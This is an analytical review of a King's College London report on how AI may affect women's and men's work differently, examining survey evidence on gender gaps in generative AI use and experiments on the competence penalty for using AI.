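# The King's College London report on how AI affects women's and men's jobs (October 2026)

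## What the King's College London report is and what it argues

In October 2026 the Global Institute for Women's Leadership at King's College London published *When AI Met Gender*, by Hyojin Seo and Heejung Chung. The report is about how artificial intelligence may change women's paid work differently from men's. Much of it concerns generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which produces text, images or code on request. Seo and Chung also consider the AI that employers use to hire and appraise staff.

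The publisher, the Global Institute for Women's Leadership, does advocacy as well as research. In a 2023 introduction to its work, it described its purpose as understanding and addressing why so few women reach leadership positions, and named Julia Gillard, the former prime minister of Australia, as its chair. King's College London's *Advocating for women's leadership across the globe* (2025) also combines research, practice and campaigning. Seo and Chung take a similar approach, closing with questions for the people who develop, adopt and regulate AI.

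Seo and Chung set out to review the existing literature critically and to propose a theoretical framework, meaning an organised account of the ways AI could affect women and men differently, with reasons to expect each one. They did not run a survey or assemble a dataset. The framework gives no estimate of how many women will lose work, and whether its claims hold up depends on other people's studies. The claims attributed to Seo and Chung here come from the executive summary, which covers the whole argument, and from the opening of the introduction.

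### The argument

Seo and Chung write that AI "does not enter a vacuum". Women and men already tend to do different jobs, on different terms, with different amounts of unpaid work at home. Seo and Chung expect AI to reproduce and deepen those inequalities unless someone deliberately intervenes. They argue that the outcome depends on people's choices about which tools to build and whose jobs to protect, not on technology alone, and that most of the people who make those choices are men in rich countries.

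It is hard to dispute that the labour market is unequal, but that alone does not show that AI will deepen the inequality. AI could hurt the better-placed group more. If it replaced well-paid male programmers and did not affect nurses' jobs, for example, the pay gap between women and men might shrink. Seo and Chung therefore need specific reasons to think that AI will deepen the inequality, and they give them in their framework.

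### What earlier research measures

Seo and Chung criticise most of the existing debate for comparing occupations, levels of education or age groups as if gender made no difference. When researchers do consider gender, they mostly look at occupational exposure.

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Researchers typically break the occupation into tasks (a payroll clerk enters hours, checks deductions and answers queries) and judge how much of each task AI can handle. The score is not a forecast of job losses. For example, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), by the British think tank IPPR, put the share of tasks exposed to existing generative AI at 11%, rising to 59% if companies integrated the technology more deeply. Its scenarios ranged from heavy job losses to large gains in wages and GDP, depending on what government, employers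 and unions did.

Exposure can lead to displacement, where AI does work that a person was paid to do and the employer needs fewer people, or to augmentation, where AI helps a person do the work and the person keeps the job. Suppose software drafts replies to payroll queries and three clerks check them. This is augmentation, but it becomes displacement if the firm finds that two clerks can do the work and lets the third go. One part of the review is titled "Beyond the dichotomy of displacement versus augmentation", and the example suggests a reason to go beyond it, since the same software can lead to either outcome. Exposure is also easily confused with displacement. In the executive summary, Seo and Chung turn the International Labour Organization's exposure figures into a likelihood that women's jobs will "be replaced".

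Exposure research takes gender into account through occupational segregation, the concentration of women and men in different occupations. In *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, Cerquitelli (2026) linked the characteristics of occupations to measures of AI exposure and compared male-dominated with female-dominated occupations. Exposure was generally concentrated in the skilled, well-paid jobs among male-dominated occupations but was fairly even across female-dominated ones, where low-paid jobs were about as exposed as high-paid ones. Which sex was more exposed depended on the definition of AI. Female-dominated occupations were more exposed to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while male-dominated occupations were more exposed to AI innovation in general.

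### The framework

Seo and Chung set out four dimensions, each at a different level of working life, and place exposure within one of them. They propose two mechanisms that underlie these dimensions.

| Part of the framework | Level | What Seo and Chung claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access to and use of technology | Individual | Women use generative AI less, have less time to learn it, and make up a small part of the workforce that builds it |
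| Gendered organisation | Organisation | Women fall behind without AI, and colleagues and managers think less of them when they use it (the "double bind") |
| Occupational segregation and devaluation | Occupation | Women hold more of the exposed jobs, and people see work they already undervalue as easier to replace |
| Overrepresentation in outsider jobs | Labour market | Employers are likelier to cut part-time, fixed-term, low-paid and gig jobs, and women hold more of them |
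| Mechanism: bias learned from data | Beneath all four | AI trained on existing data absorbs gender bias and can amplify it |
| Mechanism: unpaid care | Beneath all four | Women's larger share of unpaid care lowers the value people put on "women's work" and leaves women less time to retrain |

In the table, "devaluation" is the thesis that people pay less for work and respect it less because women do it. "Outsider jobs" are insecure or badly paid, unlike the secure, standard jobs that insiders hold.

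Seo and Chung call the first mechanism a vicious cycle. If a company trains a system on past promotions that favoured men, the system learns to rate men's records more highly. Managers follow its advice, and the next set of promotions favours men again. If the company later retrains the system on those newer records, the same bias looks like new evidence. The cycle needs every one of these steps, so a company can break it by testing the system for bias or by having managers overrule it. This is presumably why Seo and Chung end by urging people to test for bias and resist it.

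Unpaid care contributes to two of the dimensions in the table in separate ways. Workers who spend the evening looking after children or parents have less time to learn a new tool, which contributes to the first dimension. Women have also long done care at home for nothing, so employers and customers put a low value on similar paid work, which contributes to the third. Teaching people to use AI during paid hours would ease the shortage of time but do little about the low value placed on this work.

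### Where the dimensions meet

The most distinctive claim in the executive summary is that AI's effects on women and men are likely to differ most where the four dimensions intersect, and that occupational exposure alone will miss this. The arithmetic of exposure research shows what Seo and Chung have in mind. A score belongs to an occupation, so everybody in the occupation gets the same one. The difference between women's and men's average exposure is then

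gap = Σ (wᵢ − mᵢ) × Eᵢ

where Eᵢ is the exposure score of occupation i, wᵢ is the share of all working women who are in that occupation, and mᵢ is the share of all working men who are. If women and men were spread across occupations in the same way, every bracket would be zero, and so would the gap. An average of this sort can pick up occupational segregation and no other difference between women and men. Researchers who want more have to bring in further data, as Cerquitelli does with skill and pay.

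Two payroll clerks in the same office would have identical exposure scores, but on Seo and Chung's account their prospects could differ. Suppose one is a man with a permanent full-time contract and a manager who encourages him to try AI. The other is a woman on a temporary part-time contract who has to collect her children at three o'clock and has noticed that colleagues trust her work less when she mentions using a chatbot. The formula gives zero for these differences because they all fall within a single occupation.

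The claim that these disadvantages "intersect" seems right as an addition to exposure research, and it helps researchers see where to look. Its strength depends on what "intersect" means. It could mean that disadvantages add up, so that a woman with three of them is worse off than a woman with one. That follows almost automatically if the separate claims are true. It could also mean that each disadvantage makes the others worse, so that an insecure contract harms a woman more in an exposed occupation than it would elsewhere. This second reading is more interesting, but it needs its own evidence because studies that look at one dimension at a time cannot establish it. Testing it would require a dataset that follows individual workers and records their occupation, contract, caring duties and use of AI.

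The dimensions also overlap, which makes the test harder. IPPR found that back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs were the most exposed to automation, and that women were significantly more affected. If the part-time jobs are exposed largely because they are back-office jobs, a researcher who adds a penalty for insecure work to one for exposed work partly counts the same women twice.

### The evidence in the introduction

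Seo and Chung open the introduction by saying that people like the CEO of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, predict that half of white-collar jobs will go within five years. In the original interview, for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%, in one to five years. Seo and Chung's paraphrase leaves out "entry-level" and changes "could" to "will".

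Amodei has not widened the forecast since. He repeated it in a January essay and at Davos, both times about entry-level jobs (Fortune, 2026). In May he sounded calmer and suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). By June he was again warning of lasting job losses. In November his forecast was that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*). Anthropic has also published scenarios for the US job market, in which losses reach up to a fifth of white-collar jobs over four years, also well short of half (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*).

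The missing word matters to Seo and Chung's case. They complain that people debating AI and early-career employment assume gender neutrality, and Amodei's forecast is a prime example from that debate. If they had quoted it correctly, they could have asked which entry-level jobs he meant and whether women or men hold them.

Seo and Chung also report a survey in which 36% of UK firms had cut entry-level jobs, with most larger companies citing AI and automation as the cause. They date the survey to August 2026, which is roughly when the results came out. The polling company Survation questioned the 1,001 senior business leaders in May, according to *First steps*, by the Work Foundation, a research body at Lancaster University. The Work Foundation's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis* confirms the 36% figure, which is the share of employers that had reduced entry-level jobs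 for people aged 16 to 24 in the previous 12 months.

The part about AI merges two separate survey answers. In one, 43% of employers, and 60% of large ones, said they had invested in AI or automation that reduced the number of entry-level roles. Seo and Chung present this as the reason firms gave for the cuts. But only 46% of large employers reported any cut in the past year, so at least 14% of large employers attributed a reduction to AI or automation without reporting a recent one. Those reductions may have come earlier, or some respondents may have answered loosely. Because the 60% is a share of all large employers, it can't be used as the share of job-cutting firms that blame AI.

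There are other reasons to be careful about the cause. The Work Foundation also found that vacancies open to first-time workers fell by 49% between 2016–17 and 2025–26, a period that begins years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. IBTimes UK's *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (2026) gives cost control rather than AI as the main reason for reduced graduate hiring. In the same month as Seo and Chung's report, King's College London's *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally* announced a study with Stanford University in which firms that adopted AI employed more people overall but favoured senior staff over juniors when hiring. That finding fits the worry about first jobs fairly well, but not the forecast as Seo and Chung paraphrase it.

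The last piece of evidence is about what students expect. The Policy Institute at King's College London, in *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), reports on 1,000 university students in Great Britain whom the pollster Opinium surveyed in April. Seo and Chung quote it accurately:

- 55% believe that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment.
- 60% think that AI will have made the job market much tougher by the time they graduate.
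- 62% expect AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years.
- 34% believe that it will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest.

Seo and Chung present these as fears, and the fears are less settled than the list suggests. In the same survey, 51% of students agreed that AI will create new jobs and opportunities to make up for the ones lost. Since 55% expected widespread unemployment, at least 6% must have held both views. The wording probably explains some of this, because the unemployment question made students choose between two statements, while the other only asked whether they agreed with one. Employers were calmer, with 37% expecting AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates and 26% expecting it to replace more than a quarter of the entry-level roles in their own organisation.

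All the student figures in the list combine women and men. The Policy Institute found large differences where it separated them. Among students, 58% of men thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 38% of women. In the wider public, 22% of women agreed that AI would improve their lives and 41% disagreed. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29, 39% of fathers and 23% of mothers had encouraged their children to learn to use AI tools.

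## Whether women use generative AI less than men, and why

Seo and Chung attribute women's lower use of generative AI partly to women rating their own competence lower than men do and seeing more risk in the technology. Women also have less free time to learn, and together these factors mean that they build AI skills later than men and their careers fall behind. The penalty women face for using AI would give them another reason to use it less.

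Several steps in this argument could be wrong. Women may no longer use AI less than men. If they still do, the cause may be something else, such as the jobs they hold. And lower use may not have harmed anyone's career yet.

### How big the use gap is

The use gap is the difference between the shares of men and women who use generative AI, or between how often they use it. Early studies found a large gap. The OECD's *Algorithm and Eve* cites a 2024 paper by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that women in Denmark were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points when they compared people in the same workplace who did the same mix of tasks.

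More recent American figures show little gap. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 50% of men and 47% of women ever use chatbots, which Pew treats as equal, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. In 2024 the figures were 39% and 28%. Pew changed the question in between, from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they ever use one, so somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might have said yes in 2024 and no in 2026. But because both sexes answered the new question, the change can't explain much of the narrowing unless far more men than women had tried a chatbot and dropped it.

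Men still use chatbots more often. Pew found that 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily. Among those who use chatbots at all, about 54% of men and 43% of women do so daily. Among employed people, 40% of men and 35% of women use chatbots for tasks at work.

These questions give different gaps because they measure different things. A person who once asked ChatGPT for a recipe and a programmer who uses it all day both count as having "ever used" it. Once nearly everybody has tried a chatbot, the gap on this question has to close, even if women and men use chatbots differently. Daily use measures habit, and women and men can still differ a lot on it. Use at work depends on the job and the employer as well as the person, since some jobs involve little writing and some firms forbid chatbots.

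Workplace surveys elsewhere also found that men use generative AI more than women. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them in the first half of 2024. Men were more likely to use generative AI at work in the large majority of those countries. The paper also cites an earlier UK study that found a gap of six points. WomenTech Network gives figures on professional use in the United States in 2025 from Brookings and NORC, two research organisations. Lean In, an American organisation that campaigns for women at work, found that men's rate of daily AI use was 22% higher than women's.

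*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) has the best figures on personal use in the UK. It analyses two waves of a government survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 adults in total, and counts people who used generative AI at least once a week.

Researchers describe the gap either in percentage points or as a proportion, and the two are easy to mix up. If 50% of men and 40% of women use AI, the gap is 10 points, but women are 20% less likely than men to use it. Tom's Guide reports a proportion from a review of 18 studies, covering more than 140,000 people, by researchers at the Haas School of Business. In 12 of the studies taken together, women's likelihood of using the technology was 22% below men's. In most surveys, that would be a much smaller difference than a 20-point gap like Denmark's. The last column of the table gives the main figures in comparable form.

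| Who and when | What counts as use | Men | Women | Women less likely by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK adults, 2023–24 | Personal use, at least weekly | 20.9% | 15.5% | 26% | Stephany and Duszynski |
| European workers, 2024 | Use at work | 13.8% | 9.7% | 30% | Henseke |
| US adults, 2024 | Ever used a chatbot | 39% | 28% | 28% | Pew Research Center |
| US, 2025 | Professional use | 25% | 17% | 32% | WomenTech Network |
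| US adults with jobs, 2026 | Ever use a chatbot for work tasks | 40% | 35% | 13% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults, 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | 50% | 47% | 6% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults, 2026 | Use a chatbot daily | 27% | 20% | 26% | Pew Research Center |

The two American workplace figures, 32% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, come from different surveys with different questions, so they are weak evidence that the gap at work is closing. Henseke describes somewhat better evidence from Bick and colleagues, who found much smaller differences between women and men in American and European data from late 2025. Henseke suggests that women may simply have started later. The daily figures are a reason for caution about that, because the American gap in daily use in 2026 is proportionally almost as large as the 2024 gap in ever having used a chatbot.

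All the figures in the table are self-reported. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) combines a survey of more than 5,000 US adults with desktop browsing data. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say that they had never used AI, but the browsing data showed no statistically significant difference in whether women and men had ever used it. Women may underreport their use, or men may exaggerate theirs. The desktop data also miss phone use. Among those who did use AI, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on it and women 2.9%. This agrees with Pew's result that women have tried AI about as much as men but use it less.

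### Whether women's jobs explain the gap

If women used AI less only because they worked in occupations with less use for it, Seo and Chung's explanation would be unnecessary. Henseke tested this with a regression, which in simplified form is

use = β × male + controls

Here "use" is 1 for workers who use generative AI at work and 0 for those who don't, and "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. The coefficient β is the gap in use between men and women with the same values for all the controls. Henseke added the controls in stages, so he could see how much of the gap each set accounts for.

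When Henseke controlled only for age, country and whether the worker was born abroad, the gap between men's and women's use of AI was 4.3 points. Adding education and seniority raised it to 5.6, because women's qualifications made them more likely to use AI, and comparing equally qualified people removes that advantage. Adding controls for occupation, computer use and job content lowered the gap to 4.4. Adding employment status, part-time work, industry and workplace size lowered it to 4.0, close to the original 4.3.

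So differences between women's and men's jobs explain very little of the European gap, although Henseke's occupational groups are broad. At this level of detail, the international classification puts buyers and medical secretaries in the same group, and they may have quite different uses for a chatbot. The Danish study is stronger on this point because Humlum and Vestergaard compared people with the same tasks in the same workplace and still found most of the gap.

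Henseke also found that the gap was widest in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the most exposed fifth, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation, while in the least exposed fifth there was essentially no difference. This is one of the few direct tests of Seo and Chung's idea that the dimensions of disadvantage intersect, because the gender gap in individual use varied with occupational exposure.

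However, that result partly reflects differences in overall use. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth used generative AI, so a gap of 7.5 points was impossible there. In the most exposed fifth, nearly a quarter used it, and a gap of 7.5 points is roughly the same proportionally as the gap across the whole workforce. Women in exposed jobs may be no more reluctant to use AI than other women, but they have more to lose if using it turns out to matter, because AI can help most in their jobs.

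### Confidence

Seo and Chung's claim about self-assessed competence has decent support. According to the OECD, Humlum and Vestergaard thought the best explanation for the Danish gap was that women tended to say they needed training before they could use ChatGPT. Henseke adds that women were less certain the tool would be useful, while men who didn't use it were more likely to blame their employer's restrictions. In Pew's survey, 22% of men and 15% of women were very or extremely confident about using chatbots.

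Confidence and use probably increase each other. People who use a chatbot every day get better at it and feel more confident, so a survey taken at one moment can't show how much of the confidence came first. People who say they need training may also be as able as people who don't. For example, a woman and a man might understand ChatGPT equally badly, and he might start using it anyway.

Stephany and Duszynski's results suggest that confidence doesn't explain the whole gap and that teaching people about AI might not close it. They matched people in the 2023 wave with people in the 2024 wave of the same age, sex, education and occupation. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the gap widened in matches where the 2024 respondent reported a better understanding of AI. The share of men using AI rose from 19% to 46% and the share of women from 18% to 31%, though only the men's increase was statistically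 significant.

An experiment in Kenya also suggests that practical help isn't enough to close the gap. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reports that when researchers offered more than 17,000 adults guidance on getting access to ChatGPT, women were still 13.1% less likely to take it up. The offer dealt with access, though, and someone can have an account without feeling able to do much with it.

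### Worry about risks

Women worry more about AI than men do, and Stephany and Duszynski examined whether this explains their lower use. They built an index from concerns about AI's effects on mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs. The gap between men and women in weekly personal use was 5.3 points overall. It was 16.8 points among people worried about AI's effect on mental health and 4.7 points among people optimistic about its effect on society.

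Women's use of AI fell furthest below men's, by 45.7 points, among people who worried about mental health and rated their own knowledge of AI highly. A lack of confidence is therefore a difficult explanation to support for this group. But combining answers in this way leaves few women and men to compare. Among people who worried about both mental health and jobs, the gap was only 6.0 points, which does not fit well with the idea that more worry simply means a wider gap.

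Stephany and Duszynski then trained random forests, statistical models that combine many decision trees, to predict who used AI every week. They gave the models each person's digital literacy, education, occupation and score on the worry index. Among people aged 18 to 35, worry was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it came first for both. The models weren't very accurate, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which means the data left out much of what determines who uses AI.

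In the matched comparisons, greater optimism about AI went with a rise in use from 14% to 34% among young women, and from 22% to 38% among young men. Stephany and Duszynski emphasise that only the women's rise was significant, but the two rises differed little, at 20 and 16 points. They also say that none of this establishes cause, since the survey questioned different people each year. People may become more relaxed about AI because they have started using it.

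Stephany and Duszynski make a good argument that women's caution can be a reasonable response to real harms, and that men's lower level of concern shouldn't be the standard for everyone. Seo and Chung, by contrast, list women's sense of risk alongside low self-assessed competence, which makes it easy to see both as shortcomings to correct. Lean In found that 22% of women and 17% of men question whether AI is accurate. Checking a chatbot's answers is a useful habit at work, and discouraging it would be a bad way to close the gap in use.

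### Encouragement from employers

Some of the difference may come from managers. In Lean In's survey of 1,015 American adults in March 2026, 37% of men and 30% of women said their manager encouraged them to use AI. The Shorenstein Center also found that employed women were less likely than men to report receiving training, mentorship and encouragement. Women and men who had this support used AI more and felt more confident with it.

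Here too the direction of causation is uncertain, because managers may encourage people who already show an interest. But a difference in encouragement could also explain women's low confidence. A woman who says she needs training may be right that she lacks training her employer has given to male colleagues.

If a firm only lifts a ban on chatbots, its men might start using them before its women do, because Danish men were more likely to name their employer's rules as the obstacle. Training would better address what the Danish women said they lacked.

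However, when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked Californians how interested they were in AI training at work, 46% of women were not too interested or not at all interested, compared with 31% of men. This doesn't contradict the Danish result, because people can think they would need training to use a tool and also think the tool isn't worth the trouble.

### Time

Seo and Chung's claim that unpaid care leaves women less time to learn is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the claims about confidence and worry. Neither Henseke nor Stephany and Duszynski included hours of unpaid care in their models, so their results bear on the claim only indirectly.

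The indirect evidence doesn't especially support care as the main cause. Many women work part-time because of children or ageing parents, so if care were the main cause, accounting for part-time work ought to shrink the gap. When Henseke added controls for part-time work, industry, employment status and workplace size together, the gap fell by only 0.4 points. But part-time work is a crude measure of care, because many mothers who work full-time have no free evenings either.

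Differences by age also count against the claim. In the UK data, the gap in weekly personal use was largest among people aged 18 to 24, at 13.9 points, compared with 10.9 among those aged 25 to 34 and 10.2 among those aged 35 to 44. If lack of time because of children were the main cause, the gap should be small in the youngest group, few of whom are parents, and grow in the following years. Childcare might still widen the gap for mothers while something else produces it for younger women, but averages by age group would not show this.

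A shortage of time could also appear in surveys as another barrier, such as a lack of training. If a man has a free evening to teach himself to use ChatGPT and a woman doesn't, she has to wait for her employer to run a course, and she might tell a researcher that she needs training. To separate a lack of time from a lack of training, researchers would have to record care hours and AI use for the same people and compare parents with non-parents of the same age and occupation.

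### Whether lower use has cost women pay or promotion

The last step in the argument, that using AI less slows women's careers, is still a forecast. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark, as Henseke notes, even though workers in the exposed occupations had adopted them quickly. If using AI hadn't raised anybody's pay, women can't have lost pay by using it less. The Danish study is probably the best evidence on whether the harm has already happened, and it suggests that it hasn't. But the study covers only the first years of the technology, and promotions can take longer.

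Stephany and Duszynski cite other research that links AI skills to better job prospects and higher pay. This is weak evidence about ordinary chatbot use, because people who can list AI skills often work in technical jobs that paid well before ChatGPT existed, and using a chatbot to draft emails may not raise anyone's pay.

Campaigners tend to describe the harm to women's careers with more confidence than this evidence justifies. Lean In warns of early gaps "compounding into missed promotions", but its figures are about use and encouragement, not promotions. It also cites a survey of over 1,300 developers in 61 countries, in which 64% of the women said that AI was accelerating their careers, but this shows a gap only if the figure for men was different. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an American advocacy group, is more careful and says that researchers are concerned about a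 possible effect on wages and careers.

Some survey evidence suggests that men get more out of the same tools. In Pew's survey, 35% of men and 25% of women said that chatbots help their productivity, a wider gap than the one in ever using them. In 2022, the OECD found that among finance and manufacturing workers who used AI of any kind, men were more likely to say that it had improved their performance and working conditions. Occupation explained only a quarter of the difference. These are people's own opinions, and employers may not share them. If employers do come to reward the extra output, the gap in daily use will matter much more than the gap in ever having tried a chatbot.

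### Who builds AI

Seo and Chung conclude from women's small share of the AI workforce that decisions about which tasks to automate, and how, are "being made largely without them". Women were 26% of the people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other roles, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). LinkedIn counted the hires from its members' profiles, so the figures leave out anyone who doesn't use the site.

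The share of women in AI jobs tends to fall as pay rises. Men took 82% of the new "member of technical staff" posts, which are research and engineering jobs at AI laboratories and have a median advertised salary of $223,000. Data annotators, who label material for training AI, are split about evenly between women and men and have a median pay of $51,000. CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* (2026) gives the typical advertised salary as about $177,000 for AI jobs and $80,000 for other jobs.

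Women hold 13% of executive AI posts at AI companies across 27 countries. LinkedIn counted a company as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs were explicitly about AI, according to The Persistent. The comparable figure outside the AI industry is about 19%, according to Carrier Management (2026), so women's underrepresentation in senior posts is only partly specific to AI. Women also hold 27% of all AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles at other companies.

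These jobs matter little for women's employment as a whole. According to the OECD, people who develop and maintain AI make up just over 0.3% of employment in its member countries. Seo and Chung's stronger point is that this small group can influence everybody else's work.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises an International Labour Organization brief as saying that women's low share of AI jobs influences how technologies are designed and deployed. The OECD writes more cautiously that this low share raises the risk of leaving out women's experiences. Both are reasonable expectations, but neither is a test of the effect, so it doesn't follow that an AI workforce with more women would automate different tasks.

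The men who build AI have been automating their own jobs as well as those of clerks, which doesn't fit a simple version of the argument that they build AI that replaces women's work but not their own. The OECD found that the occupations most exposed to AI included IT professionals, science and engineering professionals and chief executives, and that women made up less than 35% of each. Henseke names software engineers and data scientists as highly exposed to generative AI in particular.

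Cerquitelli found that female-dominated occupations are more exposed to large language models. This could be because the models handle text and clerical work consists largely of text, rather than because of who builds them.

The builders may still matter in a subtler way. People tend to build tools for problems they know, and programmers know programming. A mostly male workforce would then produce better tools for men's work, which could help men more, displace more of them, or both. Testing this would require comparing what mixed and mostly male teams choose to build when they have the same technology and customers. It would also require studying how workplaces use the tools, because managers who buy a general-purpose chatbot make much of the decision about which tasks to automate.

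## How women are judged when they use AI at work

Seo and Chung argue that women face a double bind, in which they fall behind without AI and lose standing when they use it. They cite a British study of CVs and the finding that managers praise and encourage men more. They conclude that lower confidence can't fully explain why women use AI less, and that lower competence "certainly" doesn't.

If people think equally badly of women and men who use AI, the penalty gives both sexes a reason to avoid it and does little to explain a gap between them. The double bind therefore needs a larger penalty for women. Measuring that takes four average ratings, which combine as follows:

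extra penalty for women = (W₀ − W₁) − (M₀ − M₁)

To calculate any extra penalty for women who use AI, researchers need ratings of women and men who used it and of women and men who worked without it. Ratings of AI users alone aren't enough, because the women might have received lower ratings than the men even without using AI.

### The CV study

The executive summary doesn't name the CV study, but the details match one by Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded the think tank Code For Good Now. Chatoo showed 1,000 UK adults the same CV for a marketing job and told them all that the candidate had used AI. Half saw the name Emily Clarke and half saw James Clarke. People who saw Emily's name were twice as likely to doubt the candidate's competence and 22% more likely to question whether they could trust the candidate.

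Chatoo describes these people as a nationally representative sample, so most of them probably don't hire anyone, although Seo and Chung's term for them, "UK evaluators", might suggest recruiters. Seo and Chung also write that a man's use of AI "read as initiative". In Chatoo's own article, people questioned James's effort. One said he "just needed a bit of help putting it together", which is more forgiving than the comments about Emily but doesn't praise his initiative.

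"Twice as likely" could describe a small difference or a large one. If 5% of people doubted James's competence and 10% doubted Emily's, that would be 25 people against 50 in groups of 500. If the figures were 30% and 60%, most people would have doubted Emily. The 22% figure is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. In groups of this size, a rise from 10% to 12.2% could easily be chance, while a rise from 50% to 61% almost certainly wouldn't be.

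Neither Chatoo's article nor the Fortune report by Pringle (2026), *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman*, gives the percentages behind these ratios, the wording of the questions or any significance tests. Neither mentions a full publication of the study. Chatoo also sells a training programme meant to close the gap in AI use, which is another reason to want the full results.

Pringle reports that James's CV had a 97% approval rating and that 76% of respondents rated Emily's as strong. It is unclear whether these figures cover only Gen Z men or the whole sample, because they directly follow a statement that 3.5 times as many Gen Z men called Emily's CV weak as called James's weak. "Approval" and "strong" may also be different measures.

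A gap of 21 points is far too large to be chance if the two figures cover everybody and measure the same thing. If they cover only Gen Z men, each figure may be based on about 50 people, because a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only about 100 men of that age, split between the two CVs. The ratio of 3.5 could then come from seven people in one group and two in the other.

Even full results wouldn't show a penalty for using AI, because Chatoo told everyone that the candidate had used it. Some people may have thought less of a woman applying for the job, or reacted to something else about the names. Chatoo calls the result an "AI Judgment Penalty", but the test can't separate such a penalty from ordinary bias against women. That would have required two more groups, each shown one of the names without any mention of AI.

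### Engineers rating identical code

A 2025 experiment with software engineers did include all four groups. It was part of a larger study inside a global technology company (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). In the preregistered experiment, 1,026 engineers, half of them women, reviewed the same piece of Python code. The only differences were whether they were told that a man or a woman had written it, and whether they were told that the author had used AI.

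On an 11-point scale, the average rating of the author's competence fell from 6.80 without AI to 6.18 with it. The drop was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men, or 13% and 6% according to the technology site LeadDev. Çıtak also reports the overall averages for women and men. If the four groups were about the same size, these figures imply the following ratings.

| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
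|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 |
| Difference | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The bottom row shows why the missing groups in the CV study matter. If the researchers had tested only authors who used AI, they would have found women 0.77 points behind and might have attributed the whole gap to AI, even though nearly half of it also appeared when authors didn't use AI.

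The extra penalty for women, 0.42 points, is less certain than most retellings suggest. Çıtak gives no significance test for it, but the test for the average drop allows a rough estimate of its margin of error. The margin for a difference between two drops is twice the margin for their average, or about 0.48 points either way here, so the true extra penalty could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.9. The experiment is good evidence that engineers think less of colleagues who use AI, but only suggestive evidence that they penalise women more.

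Most of the penalty came from people who didn't use AI. They took 0.90 points off authors who used it, while people who did use AI made no significant deduction. Men who didn't use AI took 1.79 points off women who did. Çıtak doesn't say how much these men took off male authors who used AI, so we can't tell how much harsher they were on women. If the penalty comes from unfamiliarity, it may shrink as more engineers use the tools. Only 41% of engineers at the company had tried its coding assistant after a year.

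The reviewers thought less of the engineer but not of the code. They rated its quality at 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, which is not a significant difference. LeadDev wrongly says that they rated the code itself 9% worse. Lean In's *The AI gender gap* wrongly says that women were "twice as likely" as men to see their reputation for competence suffer. The drop was twice as large for women as for men, but the experiment didn't measure how many women or men lost standing.

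HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* quotes the researchers' explanation that using technology for a task signals that a person couldn't do it alone. Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, suggest why this might hurt women more. People tend to associate AI with men, so they may treat a man's use of it as normal and a woman's as a way to cover for a lack of ability. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data of their own. The engineering experiment fits the hypothesis fairly well, since reviewers credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%. But allowing for this difference in credit didn't remove the difference in competence ratings.

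### Experiments that found the same penalty for both sexes

Other researchers have looked for a larger penalty for women and not found one. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, reports that the penalty appeared regardless of the employee's age, occupation or gender, although Reif had expected that the employee's characteristics might matter.

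In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors who either used AI or never did. People saw the doctors who used AI as colder and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The penalty did not differ significantly between female and male doctors.

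Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Penalizing Transparency?*, where they asked 1,970 people to rate a news article. A note saying that AI had helped with the article lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and not significantly more for female authors. This is weaker evidence against the double bind than the large sample suggests, because a difference between women's and men's penalties is hard to detect when the penalty itself is so small, and about a quarter of the readers didn't correctly remember the author's gender.

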